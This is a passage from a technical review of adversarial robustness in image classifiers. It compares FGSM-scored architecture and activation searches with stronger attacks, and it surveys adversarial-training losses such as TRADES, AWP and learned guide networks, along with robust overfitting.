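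A network can score high under FGSM even when the search did not select for it. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2022) attacked five networks from searches that did not consider robustness. At 8/255, their accuracy under FGSM ranged from 16.37% to 55.06%. Giving FGSM ten random starts reduced this to between 6.19% and 26.92%, and 50 steps of an iterative attack reduced it to zero for every network. The highest FGSM accuracy, 55.06%, exceeds NERO-Net's 44.76% on the same measure, though that network was trained differently, including with Cutout.

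One of those five, DENSER, also kept 18.10% accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5. NERO-Net's search method descends from the one that produced DENSER, so NERO-Net's resistance to L2 attacks under standard training may come more from the kinds of network the method can build than from the FGSM score.

### Why a stronger attack would leave nothing to select

Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM partly because it takes little compute, but that is a weak reason here. The fittest networks trained for about 50 epochs on average, and testing one of them with 20-step PGD would add only about 3% to the number of gradients computed.

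Their other reason is much stronger. Without adversarial training, every candidate's accuracy would probably fall to nearly zero under a strong attack, so the search couldn't distinguish slightly better networks from slightly worse ones.

If 0.13% of the best network's 3,062 correct answers survived, that would be four images, and its fitness would be 0.022. A fifth surviving image would raise the fitness to 0.027, while raising clean accuracy from 87% to 100% with the same share surviving would change it by less than 0.001. The search would therefore select almost entirely on luck with a few images. The network that always answers "cat" has a fitness of 0.106, so it would beat every real classifier if the safeguard didn't catch it.

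It is hard to choose a score when searching for robustness at 8/255 without adversarial training. FGSM scores differ widely between candidates, but the differences may have almost nothing to do with robustness. PGD measures robustness much better but gives almost every candidate the same score. Evolving a loss has the same problem unless some loss in the search space can produce real robustness from unaltered images, and label smoothing and logit squeezing give little reason to expect one.

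Other architecture searches have run into the same difficulty. Liu and Jin (2021), in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, left out the Carlini–Wagner attack because nearly every architecture would score zero and it takes too much computation. They scored each new architecture on one attack drawn at random from five, relative to how 18 hand-designed networks did. This makes it harder for the search to exploit the weakness of one attack, but it doesn't help if all the candidates fail under the stronger ones. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) used 20-step PGD only on adversarially trained networks. It tested networks with standard training only with FGSM, which would not have revealed a collapse like NERO-Net's.

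### Smaller budgets and better scores

The most promising remedy is a smaller perturbation budget. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small architectures with standard training. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under APGD was 54.02%, so a strong attack still leaves plenty to select on. (They ran APGD only on cross-entropy, so masking might account for part of that figure.)

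They also ran searches that used FGSM at 1/255 as the score. The table compares local search, their most successful method, using this score and using clean accuracy. The bottom row gives the best result in each column, and these may come from different networks.

| Selected on | No attack | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 |
| FGSM accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 |
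| Best available | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 |

Unlike in NERO-Net, selecting on FGSM helped under the stronger attacks. But the search found almost the best possible network for FGSM and gained only 4.4 of the 35 points available under APGD. A search with this budget could select on APGD directly and would probably do much better.

In tests by Devaguptapu and colleagues, selecting by FGSM accuracy would also have picked the wrong network. NSGA-Net kept 66.08% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 53.53% for the hand-designed DenseNet-169, but under ten-step PGD NSGA-Net kept only 11.10% and DenseNet-169 kept 26.21%. These PGD accuracies are surprisingly high for standard training at the stated budget of 8/255, and pixel scaling may explain them. In 2022, Valentim and colleagues applied the same budget to standardised pixels, which made the attack about a quarter as large, and one NSGA-Net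 variant had similar accuracies of 63.64% under FGSM and 12.70% under a ten-step attack. If Devaguptapu and colleagues did the same, the ranking of their two networks reversed at a budget of around 2/255.

Robustness at a budget as small as 1/255 may not carry over to 8/255. SAM's advantage, for example, had already shrunk by more than half at 2/255. A search could instead measure the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image and use the median as its score. That score wouldn't collapse to zero, and FAB, one of AutoAttack's components, searches for such changes. It would still overestimate robustness whenever FAB missed a smaller change.

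Margins are another way to distinguish networks that all fail under PGD. The search could record how far the correct logit is below the largest wrong one after the attack, instead of counting correct answers. But shrinking all the logits narrows this gap without changing any answer. A search over loss functions could easily exploit this, because the loss controls how large the logits become. A ratio such as DLR would remove the effect of scale, but not other kinds of masking.

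Measures of smoothness have predicted robustness with mixed success. Jung and colleagues measured how strongly each network's outputs respond to small pixel changes, using the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' slopes with respect to the pixels. This measure predicted the networks' ranking well under FGSM and other attacks with small budgets, but not at larger budgets, especially under APGD. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian gave similar results.

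A stronger final test is necessary whatever score guides the search, but it can only reject bad results. At 8/255, it would probably have rejected every NERO-Net candidate with standard training. A stronger test becomes useful during the search once some candidates can pass it. Dong and colleagues describe a "bi-fidelity" architecture search that uses quick evaluations for most candidates and saves slower robustness tests for fewer of them. Combining that approach with a small perturbation budget would make it possible to correct the FGSM score with AutoAttack early in the search.

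### A search over activation functions

*Learning Activation Functions for Adversarial Attack Resilience in CNNs* (Salimi, Loni and Sirjani, 2023) reports gains under multi-step attacks as well as FGSM. The method keeps the architecture fixed and searches for new activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network's layers. For each layer, the search can choose one of seven standard functions, scale one, or combine two by adding, subtracting, multiplying or nesting them. It uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, followed by a form of hill climbing.

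The search minimises 100 minus the accuracy under attack. Unlike NERO-Net's fitness, this objective has no separate term for clean accuracy. The method doesn't require adversarial training.

Compared with ReLU, the new functions raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 23.8 points under FGSM, 18.0 under BIM (PGD without the random start) and 17.3 under PGD. The abstract gives slightly lower gains of 22.8, 17.1 and 16.6. On AlexNet, the largest gain was 15.9 points under PGD, compared with 10.1 under FGSM.

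These results are better evidence than an FGSM score alone, because the gains survived a change of attack. But Salimi and colleagues don't give the number of PGD steps or the step size, and they don't say whether they ran a separate search for each attack. If they did, the PGD result comes from the same attack that selected the functions. They also ran no gradient-free attack, AutoAttack or adaptive attack. The candidate functions include the sigmoid, which flattens for large inputs and can make gradients vanish, so a search scored by gradient attacks could favour gradient masking. Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network also did well under PGD before a stronger attack broke it, so a 17-point gain under PGD could also disappear under a stronger attack.

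## Losses used inside adversarial training

The NERO-Net search had to use a weak attack because a strong one would have reduced every candidate's accuracy to almost zero. Adversarially trained networks still classify about half of CIFAR-10's test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, so researchers can use a strong attack to compare loss functions.

### The min-max objective and TRADES

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as two nested problems, a form of robust optimisation that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner problem is to find, for each image x, the allowed image x′ that maximises the loss. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimise the worst-case risk, which is the average of these maximum losses.

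For each batch of images, PGD performs the inner maximisation, usually in ten steps. Gradient descent then changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Classic adversarial training uses cross-entropy as the loss for both the attack and the weight update.

TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to cause a mistake. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

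CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

CE is cross-entropy on the original image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which measures how much the probabilities q on the attacked image differ from the probabilities p on the original, and is zero only when they are identical. Lowering the divergence pushes the decision boundary away from the images, and β sets the weight of this term relative to accuracy on the original images.

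The network gave the earlier photograph probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for ship. If an attack changes these to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the network answers "dog". Classic adversarial training uses only the attacked version and gives a loss of −log 0.45, or 0.80. TRADES gives 0.35 for the original plus β times 0.13, or 0.48 with β = 1 and 1.15 with β = 6.

The KL term doesn't contain the label. If the network classified a cat as a ship with equal confidence before and after the attack, the term would be zero, and only the cross-entropy term would correct the mistake. A variant called MART multiplies the KL term by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class on the unaltered image, so consistency counts most on images the network gets wrong.

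The choice of attack still matters a great deal. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on a Wide ResNet 34-10, including GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. The table lists robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Classic adversarial training | 55.08 | 51.69 |
| TRADES | 56.10 | 53.40 |
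| MART | 58.56 | 51.10 |
| GAIRAT | 59.54 | 40.30 |

GAIRAT ranks first and classic training last under PGD, but under AutoAttack GAIRAT ranks last by more than ten points. Most of GAIRAT's drop comes from the attacker's loss. Its accuracy was 58.74% under fifty steps of PGD but 45.57% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the gap between logits instead of cross-entropy. The title of *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) indicates that the robustness of TRADES can also be overestimated.

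### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that, past a certain point in adversarial training, a network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Ordinary training can usually continue indefinitely without making the network worse on new images.

A Wide ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut at epochs 100 and 150. Its robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and ended at 48.6%. Robust accuracy also peaked and then fell on every other dataset tested. The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD.

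| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Adversarial training can produce a network that is much more robust on its training images than on test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that an 18-layer preactivation ResNet finished training with 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. For networks trained on unaltered images, the gap in ordinary accuracy was always below 10 points.

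Rice and colleagues used PGD rather than AutoAttack, so their figures are probably a few points too high. But results from the two attacks differ by only three or four points on classic adversarially trained networks, so the choice of attack is unlikely to have produced an eight-point decline.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy was highest. Rice and colleagues chose that point using 1,000 held-out training images rather than the test set. With this method, an 18-layer ResNet reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% at the best point in hindsight.

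Early stopping also explained much of the apparent progress in loss functions. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement over classic adversarial training. Rice and colleagues stopped classic training early and got 57.7% with the same architecture and the same kind of attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

#### Do ordinary remedies for overfitting help?

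Gonzalez and Miikkulainen expect a loss that reduces overfitting to increase robustness too. Rice and colleagues tested other regularisers in adversarial training, tuning each one separately on the 18-layer ResNet. Their tests are a good check on this expectation because robust overfitting is severe and adversarial training produces real robustness for a regulariser to preserve.

| Method | Best during training | End of training |
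|---|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Cutout and mixup made the decline much smaller, so less overfitting did mean more measured robustness at the end of training. But they hardly changed the peak, and neither beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Only the extra images raised the peak substantially. (Their low final average reflects large swings from epoch to epoch more than a steady decline.)

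This supports a narrower version of the overfitting explanation, in which a regulariser can preserve robustness that training on attacked images has already produced. In standard training, a network has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255 at any stage, so a regulariser has no robustness to preserve.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) raises the peak as well as reducing the decline. It attacks the weights and the images together:

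1. Attack each image in the batch with PGD.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that most raises the loss over the whole attacked batch. Limit the shift in each layer to a small fraction γ of that layer's norm, typically 0.5% or 1%.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights, then apply it to the original weights.

AWP is close to running SAM on attacked images. One weight step per batch is enough, and AWP adds only about 8% to the training time because the image attack already takes most of the computation.

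The table gives accuracy in percent under 20-step PGD for the 18-layer ResNet.

| Dataset | Classic, best | Classic, end | With AWP, best | With AWP, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 |

AWP also raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet 34-10 under AutoAttack, from 52.60% to 54.04% with classic adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. Accuracy was higher under the gradient-free SPSA attack than under PGD in every case, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

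AWP works by flattening the loss on attacked images with respect to the weights, but the flattest network wasn't the most robust. Robust accuracy on test images equals robust accuracy on training images minus the gap between them, and flatness reduces only the gap. An early-stopped network had the smallest gap of the methods compared, but its robust accuracy on training images was only about 60%. Setting γ to 2% gave the flattest minimum but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.

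The direction of the weight change matters too. Random changes had to be at least 60% as large as the weights to flatten the loss noticeably, and at that size they damaged training. Training for flatness in random directions gave almost no benefit here, and Gonzalez measured TaylorGLO's accuracy basins along a random direction.

### Better formulas

#### Taking the KL term apart

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that the KL term trains a network exactly as the sum of two simpler losses would. The result follows from differentiating KL. Let a be the logits on the unaltered image, b the logits on the attacked image, and p and q the matching probabilities. The slopes are

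- for the attacked logits: qₖ − pₖ
- for the original logits: Σⱼ pₖpⱼ[(aₖ − aⱼ) − (bₖ − bⱼ)].

The loss has the same slope with respect to the attacked logits as cross-entropy with p as the label. TRADES therefore trains the network on attacked images with soft labels, similar to those in label smoothing, except that the network supplies the labels itself. In the cat example, the slopes are about −0.26 for cat, +0.24 for dog and +0.02 for ship, so gradient descent raises the cat logit and lowers the other two.

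The slope for the original logits comes from a weighted squared error,

¼ Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ[(aᵢ − aⱼ) − (bᵢ − bⱼ)]²,

with the attacked logits and the weights pᵢpⱼ held fixed. It compares the gap between each pair of logits before and after the attack. The weight is 0.18 for cat and dog but only 0.02 for cat and ship, so the loss concentrates on the likeliest confusion.

Writing KL this way suggests two changes. In the original, the squared error adjusts only the logits on the unaltered image. Cui and colleagues removed this asymmetry, which matters most in knowledge distillation, where one network learns from another whose outputs are fixed. The squared error then has no logits to adjust, so it has no effect. They also added information about each class as a whole to reduce the bias from individual images. Otherwise, a wrong prediction for one cat image would give that image's pairs of logits the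 wrong weights.

The code page for *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler (DKL) Divergence Loss* dates its AutoAttack records to May 2023. Its successor, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, adds a smoother weight function and reports a new best result on RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still uses the improved loss to fine-tune networks, with ten attack steps that maximise the same loss.

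#### Losses that estimate the distance to the boundary

Elsayed and colleagues designed a loss that takes account of both the correct logit's lead and how quickly that lead shrinks as the pixels change. As Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, explain, it estimates the distance from an image to the boundary with another class as

R = (correct logit − other logit) / (sum of the absolute slopes of that difference with respect to the pixels).

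Dividing a lead of 9.1 by a slope total of 455 gives an estimated distance, R, of 0.02, which is less than the standard budget of 0.031. A lead of 1.43 and a slope total of 28.6 give an R of 0.05, so the less confident network would be safer if the straight-line estimate is accurate. The loss penalises any R below a chosen minimum.

Differentiating the slopes again would take too much computation, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant in each weight update. The update can then only push toward a larger lead. If it does so by scaling up all the logits, the slopes grow in proportion and the true distance doesn't change.

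A later method, DyART, avoids this by using FAB to find a nearby boundary point and applying a formula for how that point moves with the weights. It also concentrates on the smallest distances, ignores misclassified images, and starts only after a period of ordinary training. Brooks and colleagues added these features to the simpler loss one at a time, a good way to find out which ones matter.

#### Can a network be too consistent?

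TRADES and related losses reward a network for giving the same output before and after an attack. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that training can enforce this consistency too strongly. They found that successful attacks changed the logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 less than failed attacks did. They found the reverse in networks trained on unaltered images.

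They concluded that the network had overfit the images it misclassified, which left its decision boundary poorly placed. To fix this, they trained the network so that its outputs change in proportion to the distance along the straight line from the original image to the attacked one. An image a third of the way along should produce a third of the change.

Another possible explanation for the measurement is that images that start close to the boundary need only a small change to cross it. Sorting images by whether the attack succeeded would therefore put many small changes among the successful attacks, even if training had treated every image equally well. Comparing images that started with the same lead would help distinguish the two explanations.

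### How much comes from the loss?

New losses often appear alongside extra data, larger networks or averaged weights, so a leaderboard record doesn't show what the loss contributed. The AutoAttack results in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* allow a rough separation on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic loss to TRADES | 52.60 | 53.08 | 0.48 |
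| AWP added to classic training | 52.60 | 54.04 | 1.44 |
| Pre-training added to classic training | 52.60 | 54.92 | 2.32 |
| AWP added to TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 |
| Unlabelled images added to TRADES | 53.08 | 59.53 | 6.45 |

The gains from pre-training and unlabelled images may be underestimates, because those networks had 28 layers instead of 34, and network size also affects accuracy under attack. In Rice and colleagues' tests, moving from the 18-layer ResNet to a Wide ResNet raised the best accuracy under PGD from 53.3% to 56.8%.

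These gains are not additive. AWP added 3.09 points to TRADES without extra images but only 0.52 with them, probably because the extra images had already reduced robust overfitting. A loss that helps on 50,000 training images could therefore make little difference in the data-rich training behind recent records.

DyART's published results used ten million additional generated images and weight averaging. Brooks and colleagues left both out to isolate the effect of the loss. The gains from Cui and colleagues' loss need the same kind of comparison, with the architecture, data and number of epochs held constant.

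### What has been learned automatically

Several methods replace a hand-chosen part of adversarial training with a learned one, but they learn very different things.

Holtz and colleagues (2022) learned a function that weights each training image. In their bilevel optimisation, one problem trains the classifier on the weighted images and the other adjusts the weighting function. This is fairly close to learning a loss, since doubling an image's weight doubles its contribution to the total loss. But the loss formula is still chosen by hand and is the same for every image. GAIRAT's sharp drop in accuracy under AutoAttack shows that reweighting can produce misleading gains under PGD, so a learned weighting also needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

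Multi-objective population-based training (MO-PBT) trains many networks at once and adjusts their settings during training. It keeps a range of networks with different balances between objectives such as accuracy and robustness, instead of combining the objectives into one score. It learns a schedule of settings rather than a new loss formula.

LAS-AT (2022) learns the attack by training a second network to generate the adversarial examples. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this network as adjusting the attack's strength for each image. This changes the inner maximisation, but people still choose the form of the outer loss.

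#### A guide network

*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020), or LBGAT, trains a guide network on unaltered images alongside the target network. A squared-error loss trains the target to match its logits on an attacked image to the guide's logits on the original. The target needs no labels of its own, and removing its cross-entropy term raised robust accuracy by 2.05 points. Replacing the squared error with KL divergence made the results worse.

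AdaGAT, Liu and colleagues' method, adds a third term to the guide's loss:

CE(guide(x), y) + MSE(target(x′), guide(x)) + λ · MSE(fixed target(x′), guide(x)).

"Fixed" means that this term changes only the guide, pulling it towards what the target can achieve under attack. Liu and colleagues had noticed that the target became more robust when the guide was somewhat less accurate, perhaps because the target can't match a very accurate guide. A variant takes the square root of the added term, which makes it more sensitive to small differences.

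Only the weights of the two networks are learned; the formula and the λ value of 2.5 were chosen by hand. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, AdaGAT raised LBGAT's robust accuracy from 52.23% to 53.59%, or to 53.87% with the square root. On CIFAR-100, the gain was about 0.6 points.

These are modest improvements. TRADES reached 53.40% in the same comparison, and TRADES with AWP had reached 56.17% on the same architecture five years earlier.

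#### A learned mask

Gonçalves and colleagues added a small module to the network. The module learns a mask over the network's internal channels, and a fixed formula uses the mask to weaken their signals. During training, the module also makes a version with the signals strengthened. One hand-designed loss penalises the network if the weakened version does worse than the strengthened one, and another keeps the weakened version's logits similar before and after an attack.

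On a ResNet-18 with classic adversarial training, accuracy rose from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack, a gain about two thirds smaller. CIFS, an older module in the same comparison, raised accuracy by 2.2 points under PGD but lowered it by 0.6 points under AutoAttack.

### Evolving a loss for adversarial training

None of these methods finds its loss formula by search, as GLO and TaylorGLO do. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen left combining their losses with adversarial training to future work. Dong and colleagues list training data, model design, training strategies and deployment safeguards as things that evolution can optimise for defence. An evolved loss would count as a training strategy.

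The min-max objective uses a loss twice, once for the attack and once for the weight update. Using an evolved loss for both would be risky. With Baikal, the attack could make the network more confident in its correct answers, and the weight update would then reduce that confidence. Neither step would find the nearby images that cause errors. Keeping cross-entropy or a margin loss for the attack and evolving only the loss for the weight update would avoid this.

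Scoring candidates would be easier than it was for NERO-Net, because the search could use a strong attack. APGD on the targeted DLR loss alone came within 0.24 points of full AutoAttack on Mądry and colleagues' network, so a search could probably use that attack and run full AutoAttack only on the best candidates.

The differences in accuracy between good losses are small. With 5,000 validation images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 points, which is larger than the 0.48-point gap between the classic loss and TRADES. Testing all candidates on the same images would reduce this noise, but each candidate's accuracy would still vary between training runs.

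TaylorGLO scores partly trained networks, but robust overfitting starts only after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through a standard run. A search that stopped training before this cut would favour losses that gain robustness quickly, even if they lose it later. Compressing the schedule so that the cut falls within the partial run might fix this.

The search would also need much more computation. Ten attack steps raise the number of gradients per weight update from one to eleven. A TaylorGLO search with 1,000 partial trainings would then need as many gradients as 11,000 partial trainings without the attack.

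### Does the best loss stay best on other networks?

TaylorGLO evolves a separate loss for each network and dataset, which makes sense only if the best loss depends on them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests that dependence for two hand-designed losses, comparing classic adversarial training with TRADES on 40 pre-trained networks fine-tuned on six small image datasets.

Training used ten APGD steps at 4/255. The evaluation covered unaltered images, common corruptions such as blur and noise, and AutoAttack's attacks under three distance measures. It appears to rotate through the four attacks, applying only one to each image, which would make the accuracies higher than under standard AutoAttack.

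TRADES did better than classic training overall, ranking above it on 31 of the 40 networks after 50 epochs, by a count from the published table. Its advantage grew with network size. The advantage was clear for convolutional networks and for hybrids of convolution and attention, but the two losses performed about equally on networks built only from attention layers.

Results for individual networks vary widely. The table gives average accuracy in percent across all datasets and conditions, calculated from the published totals.

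| Pre-trained network | Type | Classic | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt base, ImageNet-22k | Convolutional | 53.3 | 66.0 |
| CoaT tiny | Hybrid | 20.1 | 52.8 |
| ViT base, ImageNet-22k | Attention | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| DeiT small | Attention | 28.0 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially pre-trained | Convolutional | 39.3 | 32.8 |

A 33-point gap like the one on CoaT tiny is far too large to come from the loss formula alone, since the same two losses differ by a point or two on CIFAR-10. Tuning is a more likely cause. The search for learning rates and other settings was limited to 140 minutes per combination, and it probably missed good values for some combinations.

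Training time also changed the result. With five epochs instead of 50, each loss ranked higher on 20 of the 40 networks. Most of these networks were still very inaccurate after five epochs, so the tie may reflect how quickly networks learn with each loss at first more than how robust they can eventually become. The same ambiguity would affect a search that scores partly trained networks.

The comparison may also understate TRADES's performance. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fixed β at 1 because classic training has no equivalent setting to tune, but 6 is common on CIFAR-10. A higher β gives more weight to consistency under attack and usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so TRADES could rank higher or lower on a score that includes both.

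Five of the 40 networks had already been adversarially pre-trained, all with the classic loss. For these, switching to a different loss for fine-tuning gave the best result on five of the six datasets. The reported p-value is 0.041, but if switching and not switching were equally likely to win on each dataset, switching would win on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. Every switch was also to TRADES, which did better in general, so the result doesn't show that changing the loss helps in itself.
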